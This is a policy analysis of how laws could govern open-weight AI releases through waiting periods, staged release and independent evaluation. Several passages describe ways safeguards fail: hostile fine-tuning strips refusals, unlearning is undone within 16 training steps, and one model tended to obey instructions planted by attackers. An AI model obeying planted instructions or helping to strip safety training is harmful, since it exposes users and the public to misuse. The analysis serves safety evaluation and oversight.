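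| If the agency says nothing | Deal may close | Registration takes effect | Trial may start | Manufacture stays unlawful |
| What lengthens the wait | Second request | Amendment, or the company's own delaying clause | Clinical hold | Extension, or a late agency |
| Fast lane | Early termination | Immediate effect for seasoned issuers | Early go-ahead | Exemption for low volumes |

If a release must wait for an agency's decision, the length of the wait depends on how quickly the agency works, and one with too few people to test model weights could build up a backlog like the EPA's.

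The merger rule is the best pattern for limiting review extensions in the AI bills that set time limits. The agency gets one extension and must ask for something specific, and the final countdown starts when the company has supplied it. This means neither side can easily gain by stalling.

The contents of the filing matter as much as the length of the wait. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a fuller merger form so that the agencies could spot problem deals within the first 30 days. A federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to a form that they consider inadequate for modern mergers. Documents alone would not be enough for open weights, because testers need the version of the model that the developer means to publish. Mistral kept training Large 4 after its hosted preview, which would have restarted the clock under the securities rule on amendments. Applied strictly,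 that rule would also delay a release when the developer fixed a safety fault in the last week, so an AI law would need something like the SEC's power to consent to an amendment.

Expedited reviews slow down when the same staff also handle ordinary applications. The EPA offers a 30-day review, with built-in restrictions, for chemicals made in quantities of 10,000 kilograms a year or less. But an EPA official told Bloomberg Law that the agency had stopped distinguishing these applications from full notices, and a backlog built up. The EPA has since issued preliminary decisions on the backlogged applications, although the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects it to keep exceeding the 30-day limit through 2026. The immediate registration for seasoned issuers avoids this problem because no official has to act. An exemption for models well below the open-weight frontier would also work best if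 developers could apply a published test themselves, without waiting for an official.

Fees can pay for reviewers, but the funding needs to be secure. Congress authorized the EPA to charge for chemical reviews only until 30 September 2026, and refunding fees for late decisions takes money from an agency that is already behind. Merger fees rise with the size of the deal but are tiny compared with it. Fees suit open-weight models less well, because a university or small company may earn nothing from a model it gives away.

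### After the wait

These agencies can all still act after letting a merger, securities offering or drug trial go ahead. The merger statute provides that an agency's failure to object does not prevent a later lawsuit. The SEC can halt sales, and the FDA can stop a trial. If an agency misses a danger, the harm is therefore limited to what happens before it steps in. Once a model's weights are published, the agency may no longer be able to stop the harm.

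Congress introduced the waiting period for mergers because courts often could not undo a completed deal, which makes mergers the closest case to open-weight releases. It still let companies merge without explicit approval if regulators did not act during a short initial wait, which they could extend. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't make a licence necessary. But a court can order a merged company to sell a factory or a brand, while nobody can give such an order to everyone who has downloaded a model. Wrongly allowing a release is so much harder to correct that it does more harm than wrongly allowing a merger, which is a reason to let the agency extend the wait on weaker evidence.

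Documents are also more useful for reviewing a merger than a model. Officials can learn much about competition from sales figures and internal emails, but a model may have a dangerous capability that its own developer hasn't found and that only testing will reveal. The 30-day period was set for reading files, so there is no reason to assume it suits a search for unknown capabilities. However, a law covering only the most capable open-weight models would bring in far fewer than 2,000 filings a year, so reviewers could look closely at each one.

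The merger penalty would also work poorly for open-weight releases. A developer that skipped a 30-day wait entirely would owe at most about $1.6 million at the current daily rate. A daily fine is meant to make the offender fix the violation quickly, but a developer can't undo a release once the weights are public. The law would instead need a single large penalty, scaled to the developer's size, or a quick way to get a court order before the weights are released.

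## What would a required wait between hosted launch and weight release achieve?

The argument for a required wait is that people would use the model on the developer's servers first, so the developer could fix problems that arose there before copies of the weights spread.

### Who has proposed a wait

Anthony Barrett and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked for delays in their 2024 comments to NTIA but gave no number of days. The group also wanted a shared database of flaws in AI models, like the one software companies use for security holes, so that developers would learn of faults found in similar models. Several developers could then benefit from what one developer found during its wait. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, signed the group's call for small delays in a personal capacity.

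The figure of 90 days comes from computer security. When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they customarily tell its maker, allow a reasonable time for repairs (often 90 days), and then publish the details. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. *Thoughts on open source AI*, a forum post from the time of Llama 2, proposes something similar for model weights. Its example is Google's attack on SHA-1, a function that many programs used to check files for tampering. Google showed that the attack worked, withheld the details needed to repeat it, and gave users 90 days to stop using the function.

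But the proposal sets no deadline. A developer would have to find out what new harms its weights make possible, disclose them, and wait until society could withstand them, even if that took ten years. If the model wrote convincing fraudulent emails, for instance, a reliable free tool for detecting them would have to exist first. Someone would also have to certify that the world was ready, which makes the proposal a form of licensing. Commenters on the post called it an effective ban, because the list of possible harms is endless, small developers could not afford the evaluation, and nobody else would have much reason to build the defences or sign the certificate. The post's author endorsed the idea only about halfway and suggested fining companies that were slow to protect themselves.

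A fixed 90-day wait would use the same deadline as computer security, but count from the hosted launch instead of from when someone reports a flaw. A fault discovered on day 80 would therefore leave ten days for repairs. A law could allow one limited extension for a serious late discovery, much as the merger rules do.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to "enforced gaps" between closed and open releases, arguing that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too thin to justify leaving everyone dependent on a few companies' paid services. It would accept compulsory third-party evaluation if necessary. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to keep delays short or predictable. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines Lab, the American developer of the open-weight model Inkling, favours monitored access before the weights are published,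 in stages that move fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer would let leading AI companies cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluation.

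Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, predicted in July that the US government would most likely "ban or indefinitely delay" open-weight models clearly more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected the first such model within six months, but said that nothing was official. He argued that attackers could still get a banned model from abroad, and that hosted models were less secure than people assumed, since outsiders had got into Anthropic's Mythos during a restricted trial. In August the White House told AI companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Lambert's two positions are consistent, because a statutory wait of 30 or 90 days, unlike an indefinite delay, ends without anyone's permission.

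### What hosted use reveals and what it hides

During the wait, the developer can still change the model or cut off access, and the government can order it to. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* recounts how a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline in 2026. People on both sides of the debate accept that publishing the weights ends this control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this loss of control his main argument for caution, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Microsoft, which opposes a ban on open weights, concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

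Ordinary users also try far more things than a test team does. During the wait, the developer may see an unexpected kind of misuse in its records, or a researcher may report a fault. A new filter on the server protects hosted users, but the weights will still go out with the same fault. To reduce the risk from the weights, the developer has to retrain the model, give others time to repair the systems the model can attack, or decide not to publish.

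Hosted use shows much less about what people could do with altered weights. The public uses the hosted model with its refusals and filters on, which may hide a dangerous capability. Once attackers have the weights, they can remove the refusals and add skills. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) gives the example of a state that trains a published model on its private collection of software attacks. A developer can learn more about such risks by letting outsiders fine-tune the model on its servers during the wait, which Thinking Machines Lab lists among its options. The developer can then see what they train the model to do and stop them. But attackers with secret data would have a strong reason to wait for the weights.

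Some dangers arise only after the wait ends. *Thoughts on open source AI* describes a hypothetical open model that is harmless until a stronger hosted model comes out a few months later and the two together can do something neither could do alone. Better fine-tuning methods could also make a previously harmless open model dangerous.

### How much a longer wait finds

A simple formula shows how the gain depends on the length of the wait:

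P(found) = s(1 − e^(−hT))

T is the wait in months, and s is the share of the release's risks that hosted use can reveal. The discovery rate, h, is the rate at which users or the developer find those visible risks. The term e^(−hT) is the chance that a visible risk is still undiscovered when the wait ends, so P(found) is the expected share of all the risks that are found by then.

Suppose that h is 0.5 a month, so a visible risk takes two months to find on average, and that s is 0.4. These values are illustrative. In one month, people would find 39% of the visible risks, or about 16% of all risks. In three months they would find about 31% of all risks, and in six months 38%. However long the wait, they would find no more than 40%.

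The first month of hosted use therefore reveals more than twice as many risks as the fourth, fifth and sixth months combined. The real decline is probably steeper because users find the obvious faults first, although new attack methods could reveal others later. Increasing the share of risks that hosted use can reveal may help more than lengthening the wait. If hosted fine-tuning raised s from 0.4 to 0.6, a three-month wait would reveal 47% of the risks, more than an endless wait would reveal without fine-tuning. With the original values, Moonshot's eleven-day wait with Kimi K3 would have revealed about 7% of the risks. Mistral's 23-day wait would have revealed 13%, but only if the preview had been the finished model.

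Developers also need time to repair the faults they find. If a repair takes a month, a 30-day wait leaves no time to repair anything. With a 90-day wait, only faults found in the first two months can be repaired before release, which lowers the share from 31% to 25%. The developer may also release the weights without making the repair. The formula is therefore closer to an upper limit on the benefit than to an estimate of it.

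### The cost in a fast-moving field

A delay has greater downsides when the best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports a July estimate from UK AISI of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. The Manhattan Institute memo gives UK AISI's estimate for 2025 as six to ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The gap has narrowed on cyber tasks, although Withers thought in 2024 that rising costs, secrecy and scarce training data might widen it.

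The next table adds the wait to the lag. It assumes that developers would otherwise publish the weights on the day of the hosted launch, and that closed models keep improving at a steady pace. The two risk columns use the illustrative values above.

| Wait | Risks found | Risks found with a month left for repairs | Months behind closed models, if the lag was 4 | Months behind closed models, if the lag was 7 |
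|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 4 | 7 |
| 30 days | 16% | 0% | 5 | 8 |
| 90 days | 31% | 25% | 7 | 10 |
| 180 days | 38% | 37% | 10 | 13 |

Extending the wait from 90 to 180 days delays release by three more months and reveals only another 7% of the risks. With a lag of four months, a 180-day wait would put open-weight models ten months behind by the time people could download them.

How much that matters depends on the user. A hospital that wants to summarise records on its own computers loses little if the model is three months old. A security team that needs to run a model privately against the newest attacks loses more, and so does a company whose product depends on having the best open-weight model available. If a model stays competitive for six months after its hosted launch (again an invented figure), a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of that time, a 90-day wait half, and a 180-day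 wait all of it.

The developer may suffer less than these users, who need the weights themselves. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argued in June 2026 that companies recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, so every week of delay hurts them. He was writing about models that the government had kept off the general market. If only the weights are delayed, the developer can sell hosted access from the first day, as Moonshot did with K3.

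### Fixed waits and waits that depend on the model

A fixed wait is easy to check, but it treats a model that repeats what others have long been able to do in the same way as the first of its kind. A law could limit the wait to models above a certain level of capability. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's comment shows that such a law would need to name the quality that matters, such as skill at hacking, choose a test for it, set a threshold score, and say what happens when a model reaches that score. The group warned against relying on any single measure. AI Frontiers adds that thresholds create a cliff, where a small improvement brings a developer under much heavier rules.

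The law could instead count the time a comparable model has already been in public use toward the required wait. If the total were 180 days, a model level with the best closed ones would wait the full 180 days, one four months behind would wait about two months, and one seven months behind would not wait at all. The wait would shrink gradually as the model's lag grew, and the rule would take account of the warning that closed models already provide. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed lead at about six months and argues that, if the closed models are safe, this leaves time to warn people and prepare. However, the rule would also keep every open-weight model at least six months behind the frontier, which is the kind of enforced gap that AI Frontiers opposes.

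Experience with a comparable model can show what a new model may be capable of, but not its particular faults. Watching the American models, which mostly resisted instructions planted by attackers, could not have revealed that DeepSeek's R1-0528 tended to obey them. A short fixed wait for every capable model, with a longer one for models with new capabilities, would address both unknown capabilities and model-specific faults better than either rule alone.

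The law would also have to say whether "comparable" means a hosted model or one with published weights. Commey's premise is that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get the same capability elsewhere. If comparable weights are already public, attackers can use those, and a further wait achieves little. A comparable hosted model is a poorer substitute because attackers cannot freely alter it. In Commey's calculations, restriction can even favour attackers if they find substitutes faster than defenders do, which is a reason to give selected defenders access during the wait.

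Any of these rules could encourage developers to begin the wait too early. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two companies racing to release. Each company's model improves with time, but the first to release wins the larger share of the market. Suppose competition would make both companies release after twelve months of work. If the law requires a three-month wait, during which nobody may change the model, both declare their models finished after nine months. They still release after twelve months, but the models are less developed. Qi concludes that any such delay leaves society worse off.

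That result depends on assumptions that fit open-weight models badly. In Qi's model, nobody learns anything during the wait, but the whole purpose of a hosted period is discovery. He also assumes that a more developed model is always safer, although further training can also make a model better at hacking. Finally, his wait starts with an announcement. If it started with a hosted launch, a company that launched an unfinished model would risk disappointing its customers. Developers would still be tempted to launch early, though, because they could call the early version a preview, as Mistral did, and go on training. The law should therefore restart the wait after any substantial training, but allow repairs to safety faults without a new wait.

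### Developers without a hosted service

Some developers never offer a hosted version. A university laboratory may lack the servers, and OpenAI published gpt-oss without a hosted launch. If the law simply required a hosted period, these developers would have to build a service or pay for one. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks already run other developers' open-weight models for customers, and one of them could host a model before publication under a confidentiality agreement. Moonshot's partners handled K3's weights privately in the same way, although each extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

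Hosting would not help much if hardly anyone used the model. A developer could comply by offering access to a dozen customers at a very high price, and they would discover almost no problems. A small model might get few hosted users even if the developer isn't trying to evade the rule, since people who plan to run it on a laptop have little reason to try a hosted version first. The law could count toward the wait only the days on which the public, or a minimum number of outside researchers, could use the model on reasonable terms. If a developer can't arrange this, an independent test of the weights would be a better substitute than a longer wait, because the testers could fine-tune the model and look for dangers that hosted use hides.

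## Can staged release be made a legal duty?

Staged release widens access only as the evidence allows, unlike a fixed waiting period, which ends on a set date whatever anyone has found. The best-known example is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, on 14 February 2019. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November, a little under nine months after the first.

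OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because people might use them to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam and abuse in bulk. Between stages it gave them to outside partners for study. Researchers at Cornell asked readers to rate the credibility of news stories the models had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. A group at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that such misuse was possible but not that anyone was attempting it. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which it considered too low for the detector to be used alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

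Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and won publicity by doing so, and they could not check its claims without the model. The delay could also work only if nobody else built the same thing. In August, ten weeks before OpenAI published its largest model, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of it, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train.

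The episode showed that a developer can release a model in stages and learn something between stages. The largest version's output was only slightly more credible than the second largest's, which was a reason to publish it. But nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full model in February. OpenAI also never said what result would have made it stop the releases.

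Each stage of GPT-2's public release was also a different model. The public had the small versions while the large one stayed private, so ordinary use revealed little about the model that worried OpenAI. This matters more today because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with size. A legal duty should therefore require developers to gradually widen access to one finished model instead of releasing a series of larger ones.

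### A rule with five stages

The table sets out one way to write such a duty. The time limits are illustrative.

| Stage | Who has access | Evidence needed to move on | Longest the law can hold a model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's staff | An adversarial fine-tuning test of the finished model | No limit; the developer decides when to file |
| Vetted testers | Outside specialists, using a version that refuses less | Their written findings, with each serious fault repaired or explained | 30 days |
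| Hosted | The public, through a server | Records of misuse and reported faults, with none left that would make the weights dangerous | 60 days |
| Researcher access to weights | Approved researchers, under contract | Results of their own fine-tuning, within a limit fixed before the first stage | 30 days |
| Public weights | Anyone | None | None |

The developer judges the evidence and files a signed record of its reasons with a named agency. The agency then has ten days, within the stage's time limit, to object. If it doesn't object, the developer moves on. If it does, it must name the failed criterion or the missing evidence, and it can extend one stage once, by up to 30 days. To hold the model any longer, the agency must persuade a court, which keeps the duty an intermediate mandate rather than a licence.

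Giving researchers access to the weights is the most useful addition to a waiting period in which the model is only hosted, because it lets outsiders modify the model freely before everyone can. It also carries the most risk, since any of the researchers could leak a copy. A law could require this stage to run alongside the hosted one, which would cut the maximum total wait from 120 days to 90, but researchers would then start before the hosted stage had revealed the model's faults.

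The developer must also keep the model the same. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting the affected parts whenever the training data, later training methods, design, tools or mode of release change materially. Under that recommendation, each move from one stage to the next would require new tests, even if the developer had not changed the weights. Good results from the hosted stage could not simply replace tests of what people might do with a downloaded copy.

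### Two existing drafts

Two documents already come close to a staged rule. Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels research organisation, wrote *Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025, and posted it again in February 2026. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026 with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

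Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they could experiment with the model without receiving its weights. The proposal bases this middle tier on medical research, where UK Biobank and the American genetics database dbGaP check who is applying for data and hold applicants to security standards. If no form of access were safe, the developer would not release the model at all.

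These tiers sort models by danger, so a model could stay in one permanently. A law that turned them into stages would have to specify what moves a model up a tier. Özcan and colleagues give no thresholds but want government AI safety institutes to set them. They point to UK AISI's "safety case", a structured argument that links a precise claim about safety to the evidence for it.

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI has three zones. A model in the green zone can go straight to open release if the remaining risk is acceptable even after someone removes its refusals or trains it to do harm. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and the developer chooses among staged release, access for vetted researchers, and hosting the model while evaluating the weights. A model enters the red zone when it crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of help with cyberattacks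 or biological weapons, and its release stops until the developer re-evaluates it.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in 2026, is the framework's example of the yellow zone. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model. It then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. That sequence matches the table above except for the stage in which researchers receive the weights. It shows that a company with a commercial interest in open release can release a model in stages, but the account rests on an announcement by Z.AI, which also helped write the standard.

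As a legal text, the framework has gaps where disputes would arise. It sets no time limit for any zone. It describes yellow-zone models as requiring "authorization" but doesn't specify whose. It assigns a model to a zone by weighing four factors: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. Because of the last factor, an unchanged model could move into a safer zone after hospitals repaired their software, for example. That makes sense as risk assessment, but a developer can't plan a release around repairs that others make without its knowledge.

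### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The closest case to a compulsory staged release involved a hosted model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on 24 June. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* described the request as part of a growing confusion in the industry over government reviews. Altman wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer" and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed, according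 to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but not to need approval for each customer. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder than Altman's memo and said only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. In the statement, OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

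CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. The launch followed on 9 July, after a restricted stage of 13 days.

No published order required any of this. An executive order signed in early June had set up only a voluntary review of powerful models, and officials had not yet worked out how it would run. OpenAI still had good reason to comply. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took both models offline. The government did not publish that order's legal basis either. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis, since it lets the department tell a company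 privately that a particular export needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the authority plausible but the facts murky. After that order, the law firm HSF Kramer asked in *License to model* (2026) how voluntary the reviews really were.

The GPT-5.6 preview was in effect a brief informal licence, because customers had no access by default. Each one needed approval, and if officials had done nothing, the list would have stayed at about 20 names. According to OpenAI, the preview would end if further testing raised no concerns, but this condition didn't specify which tests mattered or what score would count as a concern.

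The case shows that a government can get a large company to hold back a finished product for two weeks, and that officials can test it in that time with the developer's help. It is much weaker evidence about open weights, because OpenAI kept control of the model throughout. Officials could allow the launch knowing that the company could still restrict the model afterwards. An agency deciding on the last stage of an open-weight release would not have that fallback, so it would probably take longer.

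### Can exit criteria be precise enough?

An exit criterion is the result a model must achieve before it leaves a stage. Anthony Barrett's proposal for staged release, which NTIA quoted in 2024, had vague exit criteria. He proposed that developers wait a "sufficient" time without substantial harm and reach a "sufficient" level of confidence in their risk management. A careful developer and a careless one could both claim to have met these criteria, and an agency could delay either one's release.

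OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. A law could use this kind of outcome as a criterion, because two testers who watched the same attempt would agree on whether the attack worked. An open-weight model would have to be tested after hostile fine-tuning.

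Even a precise criterion leaves statistical doubt. Suppose a model may move on if, after hostile fine-tuning, it solves at most 5 percentage points more hacking tasks than the best open-weight model already public. On a set of 200 tasks, the public model solves 80 (40%) and the new one 88 (44%). The difference is 4 points, so the new model appears to pass. But the margin of error on that difference, at the usual 95% level, is

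1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.44 × 0.56/200) ≈ 0.097

or nearly 10 points either way, if the two sets of results are independent. The true difference could be anything from about −6 to 14 points. With 2,000 tasks and the same percentages, it would still lie between about 1 and 7.

If the developer must prove that the difference is below 5 points, this model stays at its current release stage under either test, but if the agency must prove that it is above 5, the model moves to the next stage. The law therefore has to specify who has the burden of proof, or the agency and the developer will each assume that the other does. A reasonable compromise would base the decision on the measured score, but allow the agency to use its one extension for more testing when the margin of error includes the 5-point limit.

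Precise tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI conceded that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. The agency therefore needs the power to object to serious dangers outside the listed criteria, but it should bear the burden of proof so that such objections remain exceptions.

### Who can afford the stages?

A staged-release rule could favour companies that already sell hosted access. They can earn money during the hosted stage, and they have the staff to vet users and watch for misuse. A university or a small company would pay for the same vetting and monitoring and earn little or nothing from it. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that controlled access takes continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure.

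A legal duty could let developers share infrastructure or skip a stage that does not suit them. A public repository modelled on UK Biobank could check researchers' credentials once for all developers. A developer without a hosted service could replace the hosted stage with a longer period of researcher access. Models well below the open-weight frontier could go straight to release, as in the green zone. These changes would reduce the burden on small developers, but a company with millions of hosted users would still learn more and earn more during a stage.

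The choice of testers can also distort competition. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had the model about two weeks before their rivals, and that OpenAI did not disclose their names. A law should set public conditions for becoming a vetted tester and open the role to anyone who meets them, so that the developer cannot use early access to reward its best customers.

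### When a stage becomes a ban

A stage that ends only when the evidence is good enough may never end, because nobody can prove that a model is harmless. Meanwhile, the developer of an open-weight model loses its market. This objection holds against the framework's red zone, where release stops until a new evaluation that has no set date, and against the top tier in *Beyond the Binary*. Either would amount to a ban on the models it covers if a legislature copied it into law unchanged.

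Time limits answer the objection for everything else. Under the table above, the law could delay a model's release for at most 150 days after the first filing, including the one extension, unless a court intervened. The limits must run only from a complete filing, or a developer could submit a page of assurances and wait for the time to run out. A developer whose model fails a criterion would have to report the failure at once and use the remaining time to fix it.

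Under a time limit, a model could fail its fine-tuning test and still be released when the limit expires, because the agency was short of staff or lost in court. A legislature that finds this unacceptable can reverse the default for a few test results named in the statute, such as a complete simulated attack on a power grid. The model would then stay unreleased until the agency approved it, much as a clinical hold stops a drug trial until the regulator lifts it. This would be a licensing requirement for a handful of models, and the law should describe it that way.

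## What would required third-party evaluation test, and who would do it?

Each step of a staged release depends on test results, and so far the developer has usually chosen the tests, run them and judged the outcome. A third-party evaluation mandate would give that work to an independent tester.

The tester would have to examine what an open-weight model can do without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove them, and the worst harm is likely to come from people who do. For a hosted model, it makes sense to test the model and its safeguards together, since most users never reach the underlying capability if the refusals, filters and account checks work.

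An evaluation of an open-weight model should measure what the model can do without its refusals, how much more it can do when attackers train it further and give it good tools, and how those capabilities compare with what attackers already have.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is the best-known attempt to do this before a release. Wallace and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and letting the biology version browse the web. They then compared the altered versions with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time, and with open-weight models from other developers.

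The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 in both fields, and OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biology capability available from open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, though, an existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss without any hostile training. The comparison may also overstate what gpt-oss added, because the other models might have improved with the same training.

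Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers therefore improved the study, but OpenAI chose which advice to take and ran the tests itself.

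The study covered only two fields and measured scores on tests and exercises, which may not reliably predict what a criminal could achieve. OpenAI had far more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to make gpt-oss very dangerous is reassuring. But it was working towards a launch date, whereas attackers can keep trying for years with better methods and tools. A mandate could keep OpenAI's study design but have an outsider run the study.

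### What tests miss

Further training can quickly undo safeguards in open-weight models. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied "unlearning" methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They could undo the best of these methods within 16 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. A tester who only typed questions into such a model might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

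Protection lasts longer if the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological threats. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on such texts, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added later. But the models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. An evaluator should therefore test an open-weight model both on its own and with documents and tools.

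Even a thorough test shows only the least that a model can do. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and light fine-tuning. Most of the techniques improved results on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. People will keep finding such improvements after the weights are public, so a regulator should want a model to score well below the danger level. The tester's report should also state how much time, money and expertise went into the test, because failing to find a capability in two days is much weaker evidence of its absence than failing to find it in six weeks.

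### From filing to publication

The law first has to say which models need an evaluation. A threshold based on training computation is easy to check, and two federal bills use the same one, 10^26 operations. But it would have missed gpt-oss. OpenAI reported that the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training:

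2.1 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would also have fallen below it. A better rule for open weights would add a capability trigger, so that a model also needs evaluation if a short standard test puts it near or above the best open-weight models already available.

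The developer would then file the finished weights, its own test results and, if it has one, a version without refusal training. The tester needs to be able to fine-tune the model, and can do this on the developer's machines to reduce the risk of a leak. But the developer could watch tests run on its machines and prepare the model for them, so the tester should keep some of its questions secret.

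Before testing starts, the tester should write a plan that names the fields, the comparison models and the results that would cause concern. Otherwise both sides will be tempted to argue about the standard after they see the scores. The agency could set minimum contents for the plan and let the developer comment on it but not veto it.

The tester could have 45 days from a complete filing to report. It would send its report to the developer and the agency at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to reply, saying what it would repair and where it disagreed. It would publish a summary of the report and its reply before releasing the weights. If the tester missed the deadline, the developer could release the weights unless the agency used a separate power to stop it.

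### Three federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal for outside testing. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025; Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises its terms.

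The third proposal is OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026) reproduces the blueprint under its own title and criticises it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

| | FRONTIER Act | S. 2938 | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | The Energy Department, with outside assessors | CAISI |
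| Who or what is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that also have very large revenue and AI spending | Models above 10^26 operations | The "most capable" models, with no threshold given |
| When the tester reports | At least every six months, whatever the release date | No date given | Before public release, within a time limit set by law |
| If the tester is late | Release can go ahead | No rule given | Release can go ahead without penalty |
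| Who can stop a release | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The developer may not release until it complies with the programme | Nobody |
| Publishing weights | Counts as deployment, and can require a new risk report | Counts as deployment | No separate rule |

Under the FRONTIER Act, if a developer already hosts a model, publishing its weights counts as a "substantial modification" whenever the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a report that includes the results of its assessments. Because the developer writes the report itself and may release it with the weights, this part of the bill is closer to self-certification than to independent testing.

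The bill would require independent verification only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. OpenAI and Meta would qualify, but Mistral and Moonshot, two of the most prominent open-weight developers of 2026, probably would not.

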